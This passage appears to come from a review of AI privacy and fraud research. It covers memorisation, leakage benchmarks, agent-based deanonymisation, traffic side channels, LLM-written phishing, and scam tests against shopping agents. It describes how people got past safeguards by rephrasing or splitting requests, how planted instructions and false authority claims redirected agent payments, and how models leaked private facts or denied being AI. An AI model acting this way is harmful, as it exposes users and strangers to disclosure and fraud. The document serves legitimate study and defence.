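Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested VaultGemma on about 14,500 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for the larger Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. This is consistent with Google's result, because Google sampled its passages without looking for repeated ones. Some of the 7.6% may not be memorisation, because Diwan and colleagues couldn't see Google's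 training data and did not measure how often the model would complete comparable unseen passages. They also got details of real people in 2 of 200 attempts, but could not confirm that these came from the training data.

Adjusting ε, the privacy parameter in differential privacy, can't fully solve this problem. A model is useful because it learns what many records have in common, and differential privacy treats a home address that people have copied to thirty websites the same way as the capital of France. Deduplication helps with exact copies, but thirty differently worded posts containing the address would still count as thirty records.

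A developer can choose a larger unit of protection, such as everything written by one user. Sinha and McKenna recommend this where the data have clear owners, as private messages do. Text from the open web usually isn't labelled by owner. Even if it were, protecting each author's contribution would not protect a person whose address thirty other people had posted.

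## Personal data disclosed or inferred in use

Deployed models handle a lot of personal information that they never memorised, such as a person's address in an email that an assistant reads. Keeping the address out of the training data doesn't protect it in this case. Models can pass such information to the wrong person even when nobody has planted instructions, and they can work out facts that nobody told them. Some information also leaks through the network connection or the company's stored chats, whatever the model does.

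### Contextual integrity

The theory of contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. An office assistant, for example, may need to forward a sick note to the payroll department, which a rule such as "never reveal medical information" would forbid. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) use the theory to argue that injection can't be fully prevented. They list the five parameters that define a norm: the sender, the receiver, the subject (the person the information concerns), the type of information, and the condition of transmission, such as consent or a legal duty.

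Suppose someone in the accounts office emails her manager that she will be away for three weeks for an operation. She is both the sender and the subject, the manager is the receiver, the information is medical, and she sends it so that the manager can arrange her leave. Nobody would object to this. Then a supplier asks why she hasn't replied, and the manager tells the email assistant to answer. If the assistant mentions the operation, the subject and the type of information are the same, but the receiver is now an outsider she never agreed to tell. The reply should say only when she will be back and who is covering for her.

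The assistant has permission to read her email and to write to the supplier, so access controls would not prevent this disclosure. A filter that blocked medical terms would also block the sick note. The assistant has to infer the norm from the situation. People don't always agree on it, so a test of contextual integrity partly measures whether a model agrees with whoever wrote the test's answers. Where a new practice challenges an old one, Nissenbaum considers the interests of the people affected, the ethical and political values involved, and the purpose of the setting.

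### Disclosure from files and messages

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test that used 20 invented meeting transcripts. In each, several people discussed a secret about a colleague, such as a health problem, before the colleague joined the meeting. The model then had to write a summary for everyone, or a list of tasks for the colleague, without mentioning the secret. GPT-4 revealed it 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, although the prompt told both to preserve privacy. GPT-4's sensitivity ratings for different types of information had a correlation of 0.8 with people's ratings, but this fell to 0.1 in stories where the answer depended on who already knew what.

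*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' judgements about privacy with their actions. It used 493 situations, none involving an attacker, drawn from American privacy rules, earlier research and volunteers' suggestions. In one, a user, John, asks an agent to help write to his manager, and his calendar shows a lunch with a recruiter. GPT-4 usually answered correctly when asked whether sharing such information was acceptable. But when it had to write the message itself, it leaked the information in 25.7% of cases, even when instructed to protect privacy.

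*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tests whether a user's assistant protects private information when dealing with a company's agent. The assistant arranges a trip, a house purchase or an insurance policy, and the agent asks for more information than it needs, giving a plausible reason. The test has 611 such requests. Its most quoted result, that attacks succeed in up to 88% of cases, is the rate for GPT-5 on travel planning. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same task was 28%, and the average for the models tested on all three tasks was 64%.

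The models that leaked most also tended to be the most useful. GPT-5 completed 97% of the required parts of a travel plan, whereas Claude Haiku 3.5, which leaked in only 33% of cases, completed 65%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception, leaking less than Haiku and completing 83%.

The 88% also combines serious failures with milder ones. In the milder kind, the assistant gave too much detail about something relevant. For example, an estate agent needs to know that a buyer wants a guest room, but not that her parents-in-law visit every month from Vancouver. Claude Sonnet 4 failed in this way in more than 90% of attempts on insurance and property. It also disclosed information with no bearing on the task, which is more serious, in 58% of attempts on insurance and 72% on property.

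Models released in 2026 still leak private information. *AgentCIScope* (October 2026) tested agents that completed 94% to 97% of their ordinary tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which each agent disclosed something it should have kept private.

| Agent software | Model | One run | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 32.5 | 46.0 |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 5 | 43.6 | 58.0 |
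| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.4 | 68.7 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-6 Astra | 45.0 | 54.1 |

The share of tasks in which Opus 5 leaked information was eleven percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, so a rate measured in one product may not apply to another product using the same model. These leak rates are also far higher than the same models' rates for prompt injection. One likely reason is that an injected instruction usually conflicts with the user's task, whereas an unnecessary detail in a reply often looks like part of doing the task well.

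### Memories and indirect signs

Stored memories make the problem worse because they bring information from one part of a person's life into another. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) used ten invented people with an average of 147 personal facts each. Models wrote to landlords, doctors, employers and others with all of a person's facts in memory. The violation rate is the share of facts that a model revealed at least once in a task where they did not belong.

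For GPT-5, this rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the model did each task five times. The model may reveal different facts in response to an identical prompt, so a user who sees one discreet message can't assume the next will be discreet too. GPT-5 usually chose facts from the right area of life but often got the details wrong. In messages to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the financial facts the office needed and leaked 14% of those the office didn't need. GPT-5 also wrote the labels that defined a violation, although the test counted only facts that received the same label under three simulated attitudes to privacy, from strict to unconcerned.

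Longer conversations also increase disclosure. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Loose Lips*, adapted these profiles for conversations between two agents and found that leakage rose up to threefold from one turn to six. They tested only open models, none of them among the current leaders. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) describes how a stored detail can become more firmly established in an agent's memory, even if it is wrong, when the agent repeats it and the user confirms it or lets it pass. Most of the dialogues were simulated, though a small pilot with real people showed the same tendency.

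Developers who put passwords or customer details in a system prompt should expect a user to extract them. *CIMemories* used a published method for extracting system prompts to obtain OpenAI's own memory template, then presented its facts in that format.

An agent can also reveal a fact without stating it. *AgentTell* (2026) studied agents that learned something private on one website and then visited another. In 1,383 sessions the agent wrote that it would not share the information, but its choices revealed it in 57% of them. One agent noted that it would keep the user's subscription plan private and then opened the help page for that plan.

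In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight commercial models to keep a number secret, and all eight refused every direct request for it. But a second model, trained on each model's replies to harmless requests, recovered a four-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 in 82% of cases. The proposed explanation is that a model avoids the value it is protecting, and an observer can learn from what is missing.

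A detailed confidentiality instruction made this worse. With a one-line instruction, the second model guessed Opus's digits no better than chance, but with a long policy it got 64% of them right. The attacker must know which model is in use and how long the number is, and the method failed on two of the eight models once the number had four digits. For most users this is a smaller danger than an assistant that writes too much, but tests in which a judge reads the replies for leaked facts will miss some of the leakage.

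### Inferring facts and identities

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tests whether agents protect sensitive facts that can be inferred only by combining several sessions. For example, a user might ask about folic acid in one session, move a clinic appointment in another and look up parental leave in a third, without mentioning a pregnancy.

Models can also infer personal details about strangers from what they write. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave models comments by real Reddit users and asked for attributes such as the writer's location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The correct answers came from people who had studied the same profiles, so the score partly measures agreement with careful human readers. Software that removes names and other identifying details did not prevent the guesses, because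 local slang or a complaint about a commute can show where someone lives. The models' safety training did not prevent them either.

Language models can infer details that many people share, such as being a nurse in Leeds, and can sometimes also find the person's name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web search a description based on each user's posts. The agent named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

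Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were easier to find than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide. All of them also had a public profile to find. An agent might instead search for 1,000 people of whom only 100 could be found. If it had the same success rate on those 100 and named the wrong person at the same rate across all 1,000 searches, it would name 67 people correctly and about 74 wrongly. The main victims could then be people who didn't write the posts.

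A test on people who had been promised some anonymity gave a lower identification rate. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with scientists about their use of AI. The agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists, apparently named nine correctly and two wrongly, and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. Nobody could fully check these identifications.

Lermen and colleagues also built a method that compares one set of profiles with another at scale. When set so that 99% of its matches were correct, it matched 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. At the same precision, it linked only 2.8% of Reddit users across different film communities. Career details probably identify people much better than opinions about films do. The models used the same clues that a skilled investigator would notice, but at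 a lower cost, so expense no longer protects people who weren't worth hours of an investigator's time.

It is difficult for a model to refuse to help unmask someone because the work consists of ordinary steps. The model summarises some posts, searches for people who fit a description and compares two profiles. Recruiters, journalists and people checking a prospective landlord ask for the same things. A model can refuse when the user states the aim, but the user doesn't have to state it. An earlier researcher, Li, got past safeguards on the same interviews by dividing the job into harmless-looking tasks, as the operators did in the espionage case Anthropic reported. Lermen and colleagues didn't need to divide it. A developer might notice an account that looks up hundreds of strangers, but not one that looks up a single former partner, or anyone using an open model.

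### Traffic and stored chats

Information can leak through the systems around a model even if the model itself discloses nothing. Most chat services encrypt the connection, so someone monitoring the network can't read the words. But the services usually send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it, and encryption doesn't hide the size and timing of those pieces. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can record both.

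McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed in *Whisper Leak* that this pattern can reveal a conversation's topic. The two Microsoft researchers sent 28 models many versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained software to distinguish the two groups by their traffic. They projected that if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, the software would find at least a fifth of those conversations for 17 of the models, with no false alarms.

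That projection is uncertain. Even if the software had raised no false alarms on the 11,716 questions, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in 4,000. At that rate, it would flag two or three innocent conversations in every 10,000, and most of its flags would be wrong. McDonald and Bar Or recommend caution about the projection for similar reasons. They also point out that an attacker could improve the method by collecting more data or watching the same person for longer.

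The researchers began notifying companies in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined to act or did not reply. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a post about the same research, explains that OpenAI and Microsoft pad each piece of the answer with text of random length, and that Mistral does something similar.

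On one Microsoft-hosted model, padding lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% would mean perfectly separating the target topic from all others. This reduction matters more than its size suggests, because the attack scored 93.4% in an earlier test of the same model without padding, and at that level, catching a tenth of the target conversations would have meant that about 98% of the flagged conversations were about other topics. Microsoft considers the attack no longer a practical risk to its own service, which seems reasonable for mass surveillance with this method.

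More definite exposures have involved stored chats, most of them through ordinary faults in software or design. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The database held more than a million log entries, including chat histories, and DeepSeek secured it after Wiz reported the problem.

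Sharing features exposed conversations that users had meant for a few people. In the summer of 2025 journalists found thousands of ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. Users had created links to the conversations and ticked a box that made them discoverable, apparently often without understanding what this meant. OpenAI withdrew the option and worked with search engines to remove the pages, though removing a page from search results doesn't delete copies that others have already saved. A few weeks later Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok after users pressed its share button.

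### Comparing the remedies

Giving the model less data is the most dependable way to prevent disclosure, because a model can't reveal an email it never received. It also prevents the indirect leaks that a judge would miss. But choosing what to withhold is difficult. Gomaa and colleagues give the example of an email about buying a house that contains both the couple's budget, which the assistant needs, and the date of a fertility appointment. Withholding the whole email would make the assistant less useful, and removing only the private part requires some program to make the same judgment models get wrong.

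Separating accounts stops one person's information from reaching another through a shared assistant. *PiSAs* (2026) tested agents that served several users in a workplace. When each user's agent had its own memory, 10.1% of the information flows tested reached someone who had no right to see them. With a shared memory added, the figure was 36.5%, and privacy instructions did not eliminate the leak. However, agents with the shared memory completed more of their work and sent each other half as many messages as they did with no memory. Separating accounts doesn't prevent a user's own assistant from disclosing too much to a supplier.

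Limits on retention reduce what a bug, a thief or an old memory can expose, but only if the company deletes the data, which the law may prevent. In May 2025 an American court hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had chosen to delete. This general duty ended in September. Deleting a conversation doesn't undo a leak that has already happened, and users lose some of the convenience of an assistant that remembers them.

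Padding protects only against people watching the network. Sending decoy packets works about as well as random padding but doubles or triples the traffic. *Whistledown* (2025), which describes a privacy gateway for chatbots, notes that a full defence would also need constant processing times and an anonymity network, which would slow responses substantially. Few people would accept that delay for every question, though someone asking about a banned political movement might.

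Privacy instructions are easy to add, but in the *CIMemories* tests they mostly made models share everything or nothing. Training seems more promising. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained a small open model to decide what each task required, which cut its violation rate after 48 tasks on the same benchmark from about 26% to below 5%. Nobody has yet shown a similar improvement in a leading commercial model.

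None of these measures protects someone who has spent ten years posting under a pseudonym, because the posts are already public and the person searching can choose the model. Deleting old posts may help a little, if nobody has copied them. Forums could restrict bulk downloads, but that would also obstruct researchers and archives, and would not stop an agent from reading one user's history a page at a time.

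## Fraud committed with language models and against them

The details that a model can find or infer about a stranger also help a fraudster decide whom to approach and what that person might believe. The fraudster then has to build a false identity, make contact, keep up the conversation and collect the money in a form that a bank can't easily take back. With language models, the research and writing in the earlier stages take much less work, but collecting the money still depends on skilled people and on payment systems.

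### The stages of a fraud

In a romance-baiting scam, a scammer befriends or courts a victim online for weeks, then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and talked to them. The rest managed the operation, ran its technology, laundered the money and took over the conversations when it was time to ask for large sums.

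Phishing uses fraudulent messages to get people to open a link or give away information. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person, and choosing and researching that person used to be slow. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) found that researching one person and writing a tailored email by hand took about 34 minutes. Their automated tool did both for about four cents. Its research was accurate and useful for 88% of the targets, although these people had already told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field.

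A language model can write the consistent life story that a false identity needs, and other AI tools can make the pictures. The insiders described brief video calls with a swapped face as routine. But a fraudster also needs accounts that a platform won't immediately close, and the compounds often paid $70 to $100 for a profile set up with identity documents.

To reach victims, fraudsters also need things a language model can't supply, such as phone numbers, email domains and advertising. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists access to delivery infrastructure among the remaining constraints on automated fraud, along with delays and unconvincing personas. In one romance scam described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), targeted social media advertisements seem to have done much to attract victims.

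The compounds use language models most for conversation. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft replies. None reported that a model ran a whole conversation alone. The main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. Model prices have fallen since then, so cost is probably less of an obstacle now.

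The syndicates gave the final stage only to their most experienced staff, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. For this stage they also need a fake investment site, accounts to receive the money and people to launder it. The sites are cheap, but the accounts and the laundering put the criminals at risk of detection by banks and the police.

### Experiments on people

A model may agree to write a scam that persuades nobody, or write a persuasive one that never leads to a loss. Studies of AI-written fraud therefore need to measure separately whether a model will help, how well it writes and how many people are defrauded.

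The 2024 study by Heiding and colleagues compared the effectiveness of phishing emails written by AI and by human experts. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and divided them into four groups. Among people sent a generic phishing email, 12% clicked on a link. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked. Similar studies a year earlier had found that AI needed human help to match the experts.

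The comparison between AI and experts was slightly uneven because the experts sent one email to their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. Each group also had only about 25 people, so each of the higher rates has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The study is good evidence that tailored emails beat the generic one, but it could easily have missed a moderate difference between AI and human writers.

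In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to test whether language models would write phishing messages aimed at older people and whether those messages worked. They sent 40 requests to each of six models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the least likely to comply, while each of the other four complied with at least 70% of requests of one or more types. They then sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, 12 of whom (11%) clicked on a link.

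The paper calls these twelve people "compromised", but they lost nothing, and clicking a link is only the start of most frauds. The study had no comparison group, so the result doesn't show whether AI-written emails worked better than ordinary ones. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful. The 11% shouldn't be read as an improvement on the 54% from the year before, because the earlier emails drew on research about each recipient.

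The study doesn't show which model writes the best scams either. The 91 emails from Meta's model got eight clicks, and the 33 from OpenAI's got none. But at the average click rate for all the emails, 33 emails would get no clicks about one time in five.

In a study of gradual persuasion by Gressel and colleagues, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days, not knowing that one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) did so for the AI and about four (18%) for the human. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

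These results are worrying, but the sample was small, and ten of the 32 people who began the main study withdrew. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so they were probably less skilled than professional scammers. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have preferred the AI's app itself. Installing a free app is also a much smaller decision than sending someone savings.

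More recent studies have mostly asked people for their opinions. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) rated AI-written emails as less suspicious than real phishing emails. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) varied the amount of workplace detail in AI-written messages and asked participants, who knew the messages were simulated, whether they would open the link. It explicitly does not treat their answers as a real click rate.

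### Threat reports and official losses

Researchers can't ethically defraud volunteers, so evidence about actual victims has to come from other sources, such as AI companies, which can see part of what criminals do with their models. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that OpenAI banned after a lead from WhatsApp. Its members used ChatGPT to create false personas, translate conversations, make images of forged documents and track their workers' debts. They ran romance, investment and gambling scams and also posed as police officers. The network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, and its messages mentioned individuals who had lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not verify these losses and does not know the total.

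Anthropic (2025) disclosed fraud cases including a romance scam bot, a shop for stolen card details and a service that produced synthetic identities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds a network of fake dating apps, and describes its cases as notable rather than typical. Such reports are good evidence that criminals use language models, but they can't show how common the practice is, because each company can count only the misuse it detects on its own service.

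The best-known official figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims. It received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) puts the reported losses at $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. According to figures in CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026), complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for more than half of those losses.

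People aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion. HSToday puts the increase from 2024 at 37%, while AARP, the American organisation for older people, puts it at about 60%. Heiding and Lermen cite a 2024 figure of nearly $4.9 billion, which supports AARP's percentage.

The FBI also counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* reports 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses totaling $893 million. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of those losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The table, whose categories overlap, adds the average loss per complaint.

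| Category in the FBI's 2025 figures | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |
| Fraud carried out online | about 453,000 | $17.7 billion | $39,100 |
| Involving cryptocurrency | 181,565 | $11.3 billion | $62,200 |
| Investment scams | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $117,800 |
| Mentioning AI | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 |

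Complaints that mention AI account for about 4% of the losses. Their average loss is almost twice the average for all internet crime, but almost the same as the average for all online fraud. The totals therefore provide no evidence that fraud involving AI costs each victim more than other online fraud.

The 4% is a poor estimate of AI's share. A victim usually can't tell whether a model translated or drafted the messages they got, and the FBI acknowledges that its count may be too low. If ChatGPT is as common in the compounds as the insiders said, many victims of romance scams must have read its output without knowing it. On the other hand, a complaint might mention AI only because the fake investment claimed to use it. Many victims of fraud also never report it.

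Even a complete count of frauds involving AI would not show how much money people lost because of AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network that used AI to make its existing work faster and more accurate. Without a model, the network would presumably have continued with human translators and stolen less, but nobody knows how much less. Estimating the difference would require comparing similar criminal groups with and without AI, and there is no obvious way to do that.

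### Why refusal is difficult

Models refuse many requests that openly describe a fraud. In the 2024 phishing study, most models refused to write a phishing email, but most of them wrote the same email after the request was simply rephrased. Heiding and colleagues point out that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intention.

Heiding and Lermen's tests included a request for a message in which a grandchild asks a grandparent for money in an emergency. The request did not mention a crime, and they counted a model that wrote the message as having failed. A real grandchild could send the same message honestly, so some of the compliance in their results came from a request that no model could have identified as fraudulent from the text alone.

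Fraud is harder to detect when scammers divide up the work. The Cambodian network asked for translations, advertising pictures and staff announcements, which ordinary businesses also need. A romance scam can consist of weeks of friendly conversation, and the demand for money may come from a different person who doesn't use the same model.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether standard content filters detect romance scams. They generated 250 week-long conversations in the style of the early stages of such a scam and ran three companies' filters on every message. None of the filters correctly detected any of the scams. OpenAI's flagged 18.8% of the conversations, but always for something irrelevant, such as a friendly joke that it classified as harassment. Meta's filter, by contrast, detected 97.6% of a set of tax scams, in which the threats and demands are explicit.

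The researchers propose examining how whole conversations develop, such as whether rapid intimacy leads to talk of investments. This should work better on a messaging platform, which carries the entire conversation, than at an AI company, which sees only the parts a worker pastes in. They also suggest requiring models to disclose that they are AI. When told to maintain a human persona, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic denied being AI in all 300 answers collected.

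Models can also help recipients detect phishing. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. That legitimate sample is so small that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would make the warnings tiresome in a busy inbox.

*OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports OpenAI's statement that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. This ratio doesn't show that the model prevents more fraud than it assists, because OpenAI can't count scams it fails to recognise, and one scammer's conversation may supply messages for many victims.

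### Agents that shop and pay

A fraudster can also deceive an agent that spends someone else's money, and a false claim may be enough, without a planted instruction. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a simulated market where customers' agents bought from agents representing fictional restaurants and contractors. Some businesses displayed fake awards, invented reviews or alarming claims about competitors, and others used planted instructions.

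Fake credentials and reviews increased the payments that two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, made to dishonest businesses. Planted instructions often redirected all payments from these models and from GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected by these tactics, and GPT-4.1 was nearly as resistant.

Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted the lies, took the first offer every time under some conditions. A dishonest seller might gain more by answering quickly than by inventing an award.

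False claims of authority have also worked on commercial models. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes a test in which a service listing falsely claimed that the marketplace's rules required payments to go to a certain account. Several widely used models sent the user's money there, while Claude 3 Haiku, a small and much older model, refused. This resembles prompt injection because the listing gave the agent an order, but the listing presented it as an ordinary marketplace rule.

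Some web agents don't notice when a shop overcharges them. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) altered a test shop so that, among other tricks, it added unwanted items to the cart or displayed a total higher than the sum of the prices. GPT-5.1 resisted misleading pop-ups and banners well, but it consistently failed to detect inflated totals and went on to the checkout, even when instructed to verify the total before paying.

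The most realistic test so far is *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026), which gave agents ordinary tasks on rebuilt versions of 363 reported scam websites in 26 languages, including fake shops, investment schemes and rental listings. The agents used six current models, mostly their makers' smaller and cheaper ones. An agent failed if it took the final step, such as making a payment. The failure rate ranged from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

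Agents complied with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Training against phishing may have taught the models to protect passwords, whereas a payment is often what the user requested. In nearly half of the failures, the agent had noted a specific risk before it acted. When these agents gave a reason for continuing, they usually cited the user's request, and some treated a spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees.

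The same models identified 97% of the scam sites when asked directly whether each site was legitimate. They could evidently recognise most of the frauds but did not always check for them while shopping. Adding one sentence to the user's request, warning that some websites might be scams, reduced failures by 24 percentage points in the three models tested. It also reduced task completion on legitimate sites by 3 points, which seems a small loss by comparison.

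These results concern frauds that an attentive buyer could notice. Wu and colleagues made sure that every site showed a warning sign before the final step, adding one themselves to the roughly half that lacked it. They tested no human shoppers, so the study doesn't show whether agents are easier to cheat than people.

Other frauds give no warning before payment. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) simulates a business that buys from 576 suppliers, 152 of them fraudulent. Some of the fraudulent suppliers cheat during the negotiation and are noticeably less willing to lower their prices than honest ones. Others bargain like honest suppliers and then deliver too few goods or defective ones, so an agent could lose money to them even if it examined every message they sent.

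### Account bans, identity checks and bank controls

An AI company can base an account ban on months of activity rather than one ambiguous request. This helps it detect harmful tasks that criminals split across requests, and companies can share what they learn, as WhatsApp and OpenAI did in the Cambodian case. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that criminals may use several models at different stages of their work. They can also use open models or stolen accounts to get around a ban, just as they can to get around the vetting of security testers. Anthropic's 2026 report describes hackers who used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks.

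Verifying identity makes it harder to pose as a known person or company. Heiding and Lermen recommend cryptographic proof of who sent a message and identity checks for anyone who registers a web domain. A bank's customers could then tell its real emails from imitations. These measures would help victims of romance scams much less, because they were never expecting a message from a particular sender.

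They also fail when a genuine seller cheats. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) lists twenty kinds of fraud against agents that spend money, and in six of them the other party is who it claims to be. A real company can deliver a real service and overcharge for it. Srivastava and Paul work for a company in this business, but their point doesn't depend on the company's product.

Bank controls act at the payment stage, which language models have changed least. One of the volunteers who clicked in the Reuters test, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The delay gives the customer time to talk to someone else. It also holds up some legitimate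 payments, such as a deposit on a house, and a victim who trusts the fraudster may still insist on paying. Once the money has been converted to cryptocurrency and left the victim's control, the bank can do little.

Human review is too expensive for the smallest purchases. Srivastava and Paul found that the median payment by an agent was $0.007, while one human review cost about a dollar, or 143 times as much. A bank or a user could still review a payment like the $150 rental deposit in one of the ScamWorld failures.

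Rules about who bears the loss affect how hard each party tries to prevent it. Since October 2024, British banks have normally had to refund customers who are tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. This gives both banks a reason to stop suspicious payments, but the requirement doesn't cover cryptocurrency or transfers abroad. American law limits customers' losses from electronic transfers they did not authorise, but generally offers less protection to people whom a fraudster persuaded to make the transfer themselves.

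Heiding and Lermen suggest that AI companies should also be liable for losses caused by inadequate safeguards. This would encourage them to invest in prevention, but a victim would have to show which model wrote the messages and that the fraud would have failed without it. Judging by the FBI's figures, people rarely have that evidence.

Losses caused by an agent are harder to assign. A user who lets an agent make payments has arguably authorised the ones it makes to a fake shop, so a law against unauthorised transfers may not protect the user. A credit card company may refund goods that never arrive, however the customer ordered them. But few people would dispute an overcharge of a fraction of a cent, even if their agent paid it thousands of times.

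## Training models and filtering text to resist attacks

A bank can hold a suspicious payment only after the agent has made a mistake. Model-level defences aim to prevent the mistake. Developers train the model to resist attacks, mark the text it should distrust, or use a second program to screen its inputs and outputs. These methods are attractive because the agent keeps all its tools. But they only make a bad tool call less likely, and researchers have often measured the improvement using fixed attacks not adapted to the defence.

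### An order of authority

OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by role: system, then developer, user and tool. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) say the model should start with all possible answers and, at each role in turn, keep only those that satisfy that role's instructions. If no answers would remain, it should ignore that role's instructions. If Bᵢ₋₁ is the set of answers still allowed and Cᵢ is the set that role i permits, then Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ when the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ when they don't. For example, if the developer forbids revealing a PIN, the model should ignore a user who asks for it but obey one who asks for a shorter answer.

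This rule settles conflicts between instructions, but an injected instruction may not conflict with any other. If a user asks for a summary of an email and the email contains an instruction to forward a file, the assistant could follow both. The Model Spec's rule that tool results have no authority of their own is meant to cover such cases.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, by reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's answers and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each exercise paired a simple high-ranking instruction with a lower-ranking message, which a second model wrote to try to make GPT-5-Mini disobey the instruction. A short program scored the answers, so GPT-5-Mini couldn't earn points by fooling a language model grader.

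A model can do well on such exercises by refusing whenever it sees a password. To prevent this, the researchers added harmless requests that looked forbidden. Without these requests, the model's score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.95 to 0.83, and its helpfulness in safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

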